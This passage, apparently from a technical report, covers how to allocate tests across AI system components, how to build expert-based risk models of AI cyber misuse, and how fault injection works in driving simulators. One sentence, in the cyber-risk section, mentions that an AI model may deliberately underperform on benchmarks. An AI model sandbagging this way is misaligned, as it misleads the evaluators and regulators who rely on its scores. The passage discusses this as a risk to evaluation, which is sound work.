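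The hard part is predicting how the refined model might turn out. Poh and Horvitz suspected that experienced analysts could do this, and suggested that automated systems could collect statistics on past refinements. Neither approach helps with a connection nobody has thought of, because it is not on the list of possible refinements.

### A sensitive component that needs no more tests

For learning a single uncertain input Xᵢ, the formula becomes

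Vᵢ = E[max E(u | a, Xᵢ)] − max E(u | a),

where u is the utility and both maxima run over the actions a. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, call this the information value. It is an upper bound on the expected benefit of any test of Xᵢ, because real tests give imperfect information. It also comes in the units of the decision, such as euros, so an evaluator can compare it with the price of a test. A first-order index allows no such comparison.

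Straub and colleagues illustrate the difference with the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. A geological factor may have a large effect on the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years without changing which site ranks first. Further analysis should concentrate on a factor that is more likely to change the choice, even if it affects the probability less. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) makes the same criticism of importance measures, which do not show whether an event can change the overall decision. *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith, 2018) adds that designers need to know this before a system is built, when they can still reject the design.

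The assistant is an example of how far the two rankings may diverge. Suppose that releasing it earns the company €1,000 for each percentage point its success rate is above 80% and costs €1,000 for each point below. Not releasing it earns nothing. The output check's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 86% to 94%, and the language model's is 95%. The retriever's is 99%, but there is a 1-in-200 chance that most of the documents are scans, which would lower it to 70%.

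Uncertainty about the check contributes a standard deviation of 2.2 points to the overall success rate, and uncertainty about the retriever contributes 1.7, so a variance-based measure ranks the check first. But the expected overall rate is above 80% for every possible value of the check, so information about the check is worth nothing for this decision. If the documents are scans, the overall rate falls to about 60%, and knowing this in time would save about €20,000. The chance that they are scans is one in 200, so the information is worth €100. The company should spend €50 on having someone look at a sample of the documents rather than on more tests of the check.

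That conclusion holds only for the release decision. If the company were choosing which component to improve, more tests of the check could well be worth running.

Two pieces of information can also be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. Suppose the retriever's rate is known to be 99%, but the language model's rate could be anywhere between 91% and 99%. If either the model or the check is at the bottom of its range and the other is average, the overall rate is still about 81%. If both are at the bottom, it is 77%. Learning just one of these two rates could not change the decision, but learning both could. An evaluator following the greedy rule would therefore stop testing, while one who looked two steps ahead might continue.

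Straub and colleagues also separate uncertainty that more knowledge can reduce from randomness that it cannot. Run-to-run variation is random in this sense, so tests can show how often the language model fails on a certain type of question, but not which run will fail.

### Dividing a budget between components

Suppose more tests are worthwhile and the evaluator wants to estimate the success rate of a series system as precisely as possible. Component i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator runs nᵢ tests on it at a cost of cᵢ each.

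1. The share of tests that component i passes estimates pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. An error in this estimate shifts the overall estimate by the Birnbaum importance Bᵢ times the error. If the tests of different components are independent, the variance of the overall estimate is approximately Σ Bᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.
2. One more test of component i lowers this sum by about Bᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². Dividing by cᵢ gives the reduction per euro.
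3. At the best split, the reduction per euro is the same for every component. Otherwise the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving money from one component to another. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ Bᵢ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / √cᵢ.

If all tests of the assistant's components cost the same, the split is as follows.

| Component | Bᵢ | √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.855 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 15% |
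| Language model | 0.891 | 0.218 | 0.194 | 35% |
| Output check | 0.941 | 0.300 | 0.282 | 50% |

With 1,000 tests, this split estimates the overall success rate with a standard error of 0.018. An equal split gives 0.019 and would need about 1,190 tests to match it. This gain is modest, but it is larger when a system has many components and few of them are weak. For example, if nineteen components succeed 99.9% of the time and the twentieth succeeds 90% of the time, an equal split needs about three times as many tests as the best split.

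Berry (1972), in *Optimal Sampling Schemes for Estimating System Reliability by Testing Components*, derived similar results with Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution for each pᵢ. The number of tests for a component again falls with the square root of the cost per test. In one example with two components, the one that costs four times as much to test gets 35 tests and the other gets 72. Berry also warned against starting from supposed ignorance about each component, because this can amount to assuming that the system almost never works. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each of ten components in series, the system's expected success rate is one in 1,024.

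### Component tests or end-to-end tests

An end-to-end test usually costs more than a component test, but it measures the overall success rate directly. If both cost the same, 1,000 end-to-end tests of the assistant give a standard error of

√(0.846 × 0.154 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

much better than the 0.018 from component tests. At three times the price, the same budget pays for 333 end-to-end tests and the standard error is 0.020, slightly worse than with component tests. The two are equally good when an end-to-end test costs about 2.4 times as much as a component test.

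*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) shows when to test the components and when to test the whole system, for a system of two components in series. If an end-to-end test costs at least as much as testing each component once, the best plan contains only component tests. One test of each component gives more information than one run of the whole system, because a failed run does not show which component failed, or whether both did. If all three tests have the same price, the best plan contains only end-to-end tests. For prices in between, Wilson and colleagues expect a mixture, but leave its proportions as an open problem. Under the approximation used for the assistant, which applies to large numbers of tests, each kind of test adds precision in proportion to the money spent on it, so the evaluator should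 spend the whole budget on one kind. The evaluator should choose end-to-end tests if one costs less than 2.4 times as much as a component test, and component tests if it costs more.

These comparisons assume that the diagram is right, that the components fail independently, and that the inputs in the component tests resemble those in use. Small violations of these assumptions can change the answer. At three times the price, component tests lose their advantage if a wrong assumption biases their estimate by as little as 0.9 percentage points. The bias was far larger in the earlier example, where tidy passages made the overall rate look like 84.6% instead of 71%. Running more tests with those passages would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

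Wilson and colleagues add a bias term to the model to represent this doubt. In their example, the evaluator has results from 2 tests of the whole system, 5 of one component and 10 of the other, and is unsure whether the series model holds. The 90% interval for the system's reliability is initially 0.413 wide. A system test costs 30 times as much as a component test, and the budget would cover 2,500 component tests. The best plan they found has 83 system tests and 10 component tests, and it narrows the interval to about 0.160. If the evaluator were sure of the structure, the same prices would favour component tests alone. Since few AI products have a well-tested structural model, the result favouring system tests is probably the better guide for them, at least until some end-to-end tests have confirmed the coarse model's predictions.

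### When no test has failed

The square-root rule breaks down for components that have never failed a test, because their estimated pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero. That is the normal situation for safety software, where engineers fix any failure and start the tests again. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a rule for this case. If a whole system passes N tests without failure, its failure probability is at most about

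ln(1/α) / N

with confidence 1 − α. For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.001. If the evaluator tests the components instead, the bound is

ln(1/α) / N_min,

where N_min is the number of tests on the least-tested minimal cut set, adding up the tests of all components in the set.

The bound does not require the components to fail independently, because Bishop and Povyakalo assume the worst case, in which all the remaining failure probability falls on the least-tested cut set and its components always fail together. In a series system every component is a cut set by itself, so an equal split is best. For the three-stage assistant, 3,000 component tests would mean 1,000 per stage and a bound of 0.003, three times the bound from 3,000 end-to-end tests. The 15%, 35% and 50% split does not apply, because it relies on knowing which stages fail more often, which a record without failures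 does not show. If a harmful answer gets through only when two different filters both miss it, any split of the tests between them gives the same bound as testing the pair together.

Less regular systems can have surprising solutions. In *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), Bishop and Povyakalo find the best split with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Their example has five components, and the system fails if any of these groups fails:

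- components 1 and 2
- components 2 and 3
- components 1, 3 and 4
- component 5.

With 20,000 tests, the best plan gives 4,000 each to components 1, 2 and 3 and 8,000 to component 5, so every group has 8,000 tests. Component 4 gets none because it can contribute to a system failure only if components 1 and 3 also fail, and those two already have 8,000 tests between them. Moving tests to component 4 would leave another group with fewer than 8,000. A simpler plan, which divides the tests equally among the components on one shortest working path, leaves some groups with only about 6,670.

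Giving component 4 no tests is correct only if the list of groups is correct. If component 4 could also bring the system down by itself, for example by using up all the memory, it would form a group with no tests, and the bound would rise to 1. The other assumptions are also demanding. The tests must follow the operational profile and be independent of one another, and the tester must recognise every failure. The last condition is fairly easy to meet in a nuclear plant, because the protection system should shut the reactor down in every test, but a tester of a language model often has to judge whether a free-text answer is acceptable. The method also suits very reliable safeguards more than the assistant's three main stages, because a component that fails 5% or 10% of the time would not pass thousands of tests without a failure.

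### Testing in two stages

To use the square-root rule, the evaluator must already know the success rates that the tests are supposed to estimate. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, solve this problem in two stages. Out of N tests, they first run about √N on each subsystem to estimate the success rates roughly, then use these estimates to divide the rest. They proved that, as N grows, the variance approaches the lowest that any split could achieve if the rates were known, and that the excess over that minimum shrinks faster than 1/N. Their simulations covered values of N up to 10,000.

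That result applies to large budgets, and a small pilot can be misleading. With N = 1,000, each of the assistant's components gets 31 pilot tests. A retriever that succeeds 99% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all 31. Its estimated failure rate is then zero, so the rule gives it no further tests. The overall estimate is less than one point too high, which does little harm. But a retriever that fails 5% of the time still has a 20% chance of passing all 31. The overall estimate is then about four points too high, and the second stage does not correct it.

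A simple remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every pilot record, which is equivalent to Berry's assumption that all success rates are equally likely. A retriever that passes all 31 pilot tests then has an estimated success rate of 97% instead of 100%, so it receives more tests in the second stage. This gives too many tests to components that really are near perfect, but it raises the standard error only slightly, because the standard error is not very sensitive to how the tests are divided.

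### Correcting many cheap tests with a few costly ones

Stages can also differ in quality. An automatic grader might score every answer while a human expert checks a sample. Statisticians call the general approach *multi-fidelity estimation*. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, estimate the average expert score as the average over all inputs of

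G + (H − G) × ξ/π,

where G is the cheap score and H the costly one, π is the probability of obtaining the costly score for that input, and ξ is 1 if the evaluator obtained it and 0 if not. The correction H − G appears with probability π and then counts 1/π times, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the cheap grader is systematically too generous.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best fixed value of π:

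π = √( r × D / (V − D) ).

Here r is the price of a cheap score divided by that of a costly one, D is the average squared difference between the two scores, and V is the variance of the costly score. Suppose that the assistant's true success rate is 84.6%, so V is 0.13, and that an automatic grader disagrees with the expert on 5% of answers at a twentieth of the price. The formula gives π = 0.18. Checking 18% of the answers by hand gives the same precision as checking all of a smaller sample, for 63% of the money. If the grader disagreed on more than about 12% of answers, the best plan would be to use the expert every time, so a grader that is right 87% of the time does not help to estimate a success rate near 85% with this method.

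When some inputs are harder to grade than others, the evaluator can save more by consulting the expert more often on the harder ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons of two language models' answers, with a larger model as the expert and a small model as the other grader. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, they needed about 40% of the budget required to use the larger model alone. For this result, they had already estimated the small model's errors from comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when they had to use 200 of the larger model's ratings to estimate those errors. On a question-answering dataset with human grades, choosing which inputs to check was little better than checking at random, because the small model's estimates of its own uncertainty did not vary much.

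*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives another square-root rule for dividing money between cheap and costly scores. Its cheap judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the costly model, and the share of costly scores that minimises variance was about 17%. The experiments used only 5% but still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the costly model for every score. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better may therefore not need the full 17%.

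The same method could link the coarse model to the real system. The low-effort score would be the coarse model's predicted chance of success on each question, and the high-effort score would be the result of running the whole assistant. If the coarse model predicts poorly, D is large and the formula moves the budget to end-to-end runs.

### What a first screen misses

Later tests can rule out components that a screen keeps unnecessarily, though this takes extra testing, but they can't recover a component that matters once the screen has dropped it, because they never examine it. If a screen keeps 80% of the faulty components and closer tests recognise the fault in 95% of those, the procedure finds 76% of all faulty components. Perfect closer tests would raise that share only to 80%, while improving the screen from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 90%.

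The number of tests that a screen needs depends on how rare the failures are. If the evaluator drops every component that passes n tests without a failure, a component with failure rate q is dropped with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below β takes about ln(1/β)/q tests. With β at 5%, the screen needs about 60 tests per component to detect failure rates of 5%, and about 300 to detect rates of 1%. Screening twenty components for 1% failure rates therefore takes about 6,000 tests. That is a lot of testing for a first pass, and a coarse model or past failure records may be a better way to choose which components to test further.

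Some misses happen by chance, and repeating the screen with fresh inputs reduces them. A screen of 20 tests misses a component that fails 5% of the time in 36% of cases, but two such screens both miss it in only 13%. Repetition does not help if the screen never contains the inputs on which the component fails, or if the coarse model lacks the connection through which the component does damage.

The estimator of Angelopoulos and colleagues is unbiased only because every input has some chance of a costly check, however easy it looks. An evaluator can apply the same principle to components by spending part of each round's budget on testing a random selection of those that were screened out. This works better for estimating an average than for finding rare faults. If a cheap grader misses 10 harmful answers among 10,000, and the evaluator sends each answer to an expert with a probability of 2%,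 the expert has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten.

End-to-end tests also exercise the components that the screen dropped. If the coarse model predicts a success rate of 84.6% and the true rate is 71%, 100 runs will usually reveal the gap, which is about three standard errors wide. Detecting a gap of two percentage points takes well over a thousand runs.

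## Risk models built from expert estimates

Running the whole system can reveal that a coarse model is wrong, but some harms can't be tested this way. Nobody can stage a thousand ransomware campaigns to find out how much an AI model helps the attackers. Evaluators therefore build their coarse models of these harms largely from experts' estimates. The parts of such a model are steps in a scenario, such as breaking into a network or copying its files, rather than software components. The evaluators treat the AI model as a whole and ask how its abilities would change the numbers for each step.

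### From a capability to a harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to do this for deliberate misuse. They express the risk as an expected harm per year, which is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every required step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, that an attack has five steps, and that each step has a 60% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The probability that an attack succeeds is then 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected loss is about $15.6 million a year.

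The analysts first estimate these numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident records and case studies. They then choose a benchmark for each factor and ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. The increase over the first estimate is the *uplift* from AI.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. A computer turns the second answers into probability distributions and runs a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In each of many runs, it picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps a generally pessimistic expert's estimates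 together instead of mixing them with other experts' estimates.

The resulting range shows how uncertain the average annual loss is, not how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates the risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage, and advise modelling those attacks separately.

### Choosing the level of detail

Splitting a step in a risk model into narrower ones gives experts questions that are easier to answer and often match a particular benchmark. It also allows a finer sensitivity analysis. But experts may know how often something happens without knowing how. For example, a specialist might have a good idea of how often state hackers get into a protected network, and dividing that step into known methods would leave out the methods nobody has listed. Different experts may also imagine different methods when they answer the same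 narrow question, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen.

Murray and colleagues therefore keep splitting steps until they judge that an expert could estimate each step and that the steps cover all the ways AI might help. They don't split a step if data exist on its outcome but not on its mechanisms. They leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, and steps whose failures they have already counted in an earlier step.

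The experts are not asked about AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, which saves them time. This screening is reasonable for a single step, because even perfect help could raise its success rate by a factor of only about 1.18, whereas a step that succeeds 10% of the time could improve tenfold. The rule is less safe for groups of steps. Three steps that each succeed 85% of the time will all succeed 61% of the time, so perfect help with all three would raise the risk by 63%.

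The finished model is meant to help evaluators choose the further experiments with the highest value of information. They can look for the factor whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimated risk, or for the disagreement between experts that most changes the result. Murray and colleagues expect the biggest disagreements at first to be about quantities, such as the number of attackers, because quantities, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 1.

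### Nine models of cyber misuse

The same group applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network.

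Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This scenario had ten factors, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

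The study compared three levels of AI capability:

- a baseline, in which attackers have no useful help from AI
- the state of the art in October 2025, which meant solving 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities
- saturation, in which the AI reliably solves every task in both.

The estimated risk at the state of the art was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it generally rose further at saturation. The count of seven is weak evidence that AI helps attackers in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected noticeable uplift. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

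In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. For quantities, the study used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the most likely damage is $4 million and the range runs from $1 million to $20 million, the mean is $6.2 million. If the range narrows to between $3 million and $5 million with the same most likely value, the mean falls to $4 million.

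The study computed Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to measure how much each factor contributed to the uplift. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, the increase in damage would account for two thirds of the uplift. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never was.

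The study also measured how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty. It used Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of the result before and after learning one input. Murray and colleagues concluded that all four factors contributed similarly, reasoning that knowing any one of them would not be enough to explain the distribution of the total risk. That could also be true if the contributions were fairly unequal, so the finding is best read as showing that no factor dominated.

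### When no factor stands out

The analysis then gives no clear answer about where to look, but it does show that a single study is unlikely to settle the question. Suppose that each of the four factors in the ransomware example could independently be three times higher or lower than its best guess. Because variances add on a logarithmic scale, the total could be about nine times higher or lower. Learning one factor exactly would reduce this only to 6.7 times, and learning two, to 4.7.

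Whether that is worth paying for depends on the decision. The best guess is $15.6 million, and the upper end of the range is about $140 million. If a regulator would accept up to $200 million, the evaluator can stop. If the limit is $100 million, learning one factor would reduce the upper end to about $104 million, and learning two would reduce it to $74 million, provided that the best guesses turned out to be right. The evaluator should therefore plan for at least two studies, starting with the factors that are cheapest to investigate.

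A finer breakdown may also reveal a specific step to test. The study computed delta for the four main factors, but the probability of success combines many steps, and one of them could account for most of its uncertainty. The uncertainty could also be the sum of small uncertainties in many steps, in which case testing any single step would achieve little.

Evaluators can also look for errors that affect all the factors at once. Benchmark scores may understate what an AI model can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed. If this made every factor 1.5 times too low, the total would be about five times too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to their models. If no factor is a clear target for testing, an evaluator should probably start by checking the benchmark scores, since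 an error there would affect most of the estimates.

The choice of experts also affects several estimates at once. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total uplift were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. A sensitivity index for a single factor would not reveal this difference. Asking human experts about a second scenario may therefore be more useful than refining any factor in the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts.

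### Probabilistic risk assessment and its nuclear origin

The core of *probabilistic risk assessment* is breaking accidents into steps and estimating the probability of each. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The first full assessment of nuclear power plants was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts used event trees to trace what could follow an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and fault trees to work out how each safety system might fail. They could then concentrate on the sequences that contributed most to the risk. In a 1990 study of five reactors (NUREG-1150), the Commission's analysts used expert panels only for the questions that seemed to matter most to the overall uncertainty,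 an approach close to staged refinement.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this approach needs changes for AI, because engineers cannot easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Their framework instead divides the subject into an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life it could harm. For each item, the assessor holds the others fixed and asks what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. Because changing one item at a time can miss interactions, the framework adds a separate step for considering pairs.

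The framework favours breadth over depth. Assessors rate likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact probabilities, because exact numbers would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. They can work at several levels of depth, from broad groups of capabilities to individual ones, but must choose the level before starting, based partly on the time and expertise available. The results of a shallow assessment therefore do not automatically determine what assessors examine in more depth, although an organisation could use them that way.

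The two methods also treat disagreement between experts differently. Murray and colleagues keep each expert's estimates separate in the simulation and treat large differences as a reason to investigate. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors discuss their reasons and then choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid underestimating a risk. This is prudent for a single estimate, but the effect grows when estimates are multiplied. In the example with four factors that could each be three times too low, using the high value for all four would give 81 times the best guess, while the combined range reaches only nine times the best guess.

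### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) focuses on updating the model and proposes *Bayesian networks* for this. These are diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. An evaluator can enter new evidence at any node and recalculate the rest. To measure sensitivity, the evaluator changes the probabilities of nodes with no incoming arrows and sees how the final risk changes. If one AI capability affects several steps, the network includes its effect on all of them.

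The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but Murray and colleagues left out many possible links to keep them simple. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but the models don't link the two. If the estimate of each could be three times too low, their product could be about 4.7 times too low when the two vary independently, but nine times too low when they always rise and fall together.

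Jackson and colleagues also describe how measurements can gradually replace guesses. The analyst treats an expert's estimate as a certain number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects 30% of people to click on an AI-written phishing message, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of 20 observations, or 6 clicks in 20. If a trial then finds 54 clicks among 100 people, the combined estimate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. After a few hundred more observations, the original guess would have little effect on the estimate.

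Their phishing example shows the structure of a network, but they built only small illustrative models. They found no standard method for converting AI evaluation results into probabilities. The proposal therefore describes how to update a risk model but does not yet show that updating one leads evaluators to the right tests.

### Do the results describe anything but the guesses?

The main objection to all these methods is that a sensitivity computed from guesses reflects the guesses rather than the actual risk. This objection is especially strong for models that multiply their factors. Doubling any of the four factors doubles the risk, so their ranking depends entirely on how wide a range the experts gave for each. Two experts with the same best guesses could therefore lead an evaluator to commission different studies, if one is least sure about the damage per attack and the other about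 the number of attackers.

The ranges are also not very reliable. Murray and colleagues checked whether their human experts gave wider ranges when their own best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 between experts. Jackson and colleagues give an example of a forecast that was too low. In a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson, AI matched human experts at phishing only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities, with 30% of recipients clicking. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI did match human experts, and 54% clicked. Click rates depend on who receives the messages, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a sensitivity analysis that stopped at 30% would have understated the importance of the phishing step.

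Defenders of the method reply that its purpose is to show which guesses most need evidence. They argue that it can do this even when the guesses are wrong, as long as the experts know roughly where their knowledge is poor. There is a little evidence that experts can recognize bad estimates. Murray and colleagues replaced three of twelve baseline probabilities with false ones, added false reasons to support them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who challenged all three. But the test involved only one expert and three errors, and spotting an implausible number is easier than judging the uncertainty of a plausible one.

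The nuclear industry provides better evidence. In 1978 a review committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that WASH-1400, a study of reactor accident risks, had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk, when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a valve that stuck open, which had the effect of a small leak, and operators who misunderstood what was happening. The study had identified an important kind of accident even though its probabilities were unreliable. This is only one case, and the study's analysts had operating records for pumps and valves, which have no close equivalent for new AI capabilities.

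*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted whether formal expert elicitation would work for such new and technical questions, since few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Some also worried about replacing those experts with AI models that nobody had properly tested in that role.

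A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about the nine cyber models, guessed that asking experts directly about the final harm would give more accurate answers than multiplying many small estimates. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey that asked such broad questions. The experts' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a certain AI capability was widely available. The sample was small, and a direct answer does not show which step to investigate next. Still, asking a second group the direct question would be an easy way to check a detailed model, much like an end-to-end test.

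The reply to the objection therefore justifies using the rankings to choose what to study next, but not to declare a factor unimportant. An evaluator can strengthen the reply by computing the ranking separately for each expert, and again with every range widened. A factor that stays near the top each time is a reasonable target for further testing. These checks do not help if all the experts share the same mistake, or if the model leaves out an important path.

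Only outside evidence can correct those errors. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks, and comparing their models with security companies' records of real attacks. One of their models predicts a visible rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. But attackers, defences and AI models all change at the same time, so a rise in attacks would not by itself prove the model right.

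The benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Mythos was the first AI model to complete every task in Cybench, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. The 2025 study had treated that level of capability as still in the future. The harder tests ExploitBench and ExploitGym are unsaturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. To use them, analysts would have to ask the experts again what each new level of performance means for every factor, which can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

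## Simulation experiments that inject faults into driving and flight systems

Automated vehicles were an early test of staged refinement because engineers could check a coarse model's predictions against a detailed simulation of the whole system. Most early designs had separate software for perception (finding lanes, cars and pedestrians in the sensor data), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning the path into steering, throttle and brake commands). An experimenter can corrupt the data one part passes to the next and simulate as many collisions with pedestrians as necessary.

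Road tests alone would take too long. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, it would have to drive for about 20 million hours without causing such an injury. Simulation is faster, but a detailed run can still take several minutes, so testers have to choose which faults to simulate.

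### Choosing faults with a coarse model

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made that choice with a tool called DriveFI. It measures safety as a margin in metres,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is how far the car can travel before it hits something and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, a car is accelerating on a highway when another car cuts in, which reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car crashes. The same jump a few seconds earlier would probably do no harm.

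The coarse model is a Bayesian network, and the selection has five steps.

1. Draw the network from the car's architecture, so that its arrows follow the data from perception to planning to control, and from each moment to the next.
2. Estimate the strength of each link from simulated drives, some undisturbed and some with random faults.
3. Record an undisturbed drive through each scenario.
4. For every camera frame of that drive and every type of fault, set the corrupted variable to its faulty value in the network, predict the car's speed and direction one step later, and calculate the new margin.
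5. Run the full simulator only for the faults that remove the margin in the network.

Jha and colleagues used 41 fault types, each of which fixed one output of a software module at a wrong value, such as full throttle or an obstacle that disappears. A scenario had 2,400 frames, so there were 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days. The network selected 561 faults from three scenarios in under four hours. In the simulator, 460 of them (82%) were hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane.

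The reported speed-up of 3,690 times comes from dividing 615 days by four hours. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, and the four hours exclude the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. With all three scenarios and the simulation time included, the method took 58 hours instead of 1,845 days, a speed-up of about 760 times. Training the network also required 20 to 50 simulation runs for each fault. If that means each of the 41 fault types, training took 5 to 13 days, and the overall speed-up was still large, at between 120 and 250 times.

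The hazardous faults all fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Many occurred when the car first detected a pedestrian, began to brake, or was turning. In a scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane, the network found no critical faults. So a component's importance depended heavily on the moment, and an average over the whole drive would have hidden this.

The ranking also depended on how the experimenters measured it. Among the selected faults, 24% affected the throttle and only about 1% the steering. Jha and colleagues also corrupted components at random moments, often for many frames in a row, and counted how often the car got closer to an obstacle or further from the centre of its lane than in any undisturbed run. On this measure, steering ranked first at 46%, and throttle had only 7%. Steering faults often disturbed the car a little, while throttle faults at the wrong moment could make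 it hit a pedestrian. The ranking also changed with the system's design. Errors in lane classification mattered in Baidu's Apollo system, but much less in NVIDIA's DriveAV, which has an additional neural network that detects drivable space.

### What the random baseline shows

Jha and colleagues also made 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards. The comparison with the network is uneven because the two sets of faults were different. Of the 5,000 random injections, 2,400 flipped bits in the graphics processor, and these ran only on NVIDIA's system. The paper does not itemise the rest. The faults the network selected were extreme values in module outputs, and they ran only on Baidu's system. Flipped bits are much milder: only 1.9% of them changed a driving command, and the car usually corrected the error when the next sensor data arrived a fraction of a second later.

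A fairer comparison would draw random faults from the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios. The published numbers show that at least 460 of these, or 0.16%, were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws would have found about eight hazards on average, not zero. The network's 82% success rate is up to 500 times better than chance. The advantage is smaller if the network missed many hazards, because the true share of hazardous faults would then be higher than 0.16%.

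Nobody simulated the full list, so the number of harmful faults the network missed is unknown. The network predicts one step ahead, models every relationship as linear with some noise, and considers one fault at a time. It could therefore overlook a fault that causes harm slowly or only in combination with another.

Showing that the network had missed few hazardous faults would have taken much longer than finding many of them did. One could simulate a random sample of the rejected faults to put an upper limit on the number missed. If 2,000 such runs, about 12 days of simulation, produced no hazard, one could say with 95% confidence that the network had missed at most about 440 hazardous faults, nearly as many as it found. Showing that it had found at least 90% of the hazardous faults would take over 17,000 runs without a hazard, or more than three months of simulation.

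### Weighting errors by their consequences

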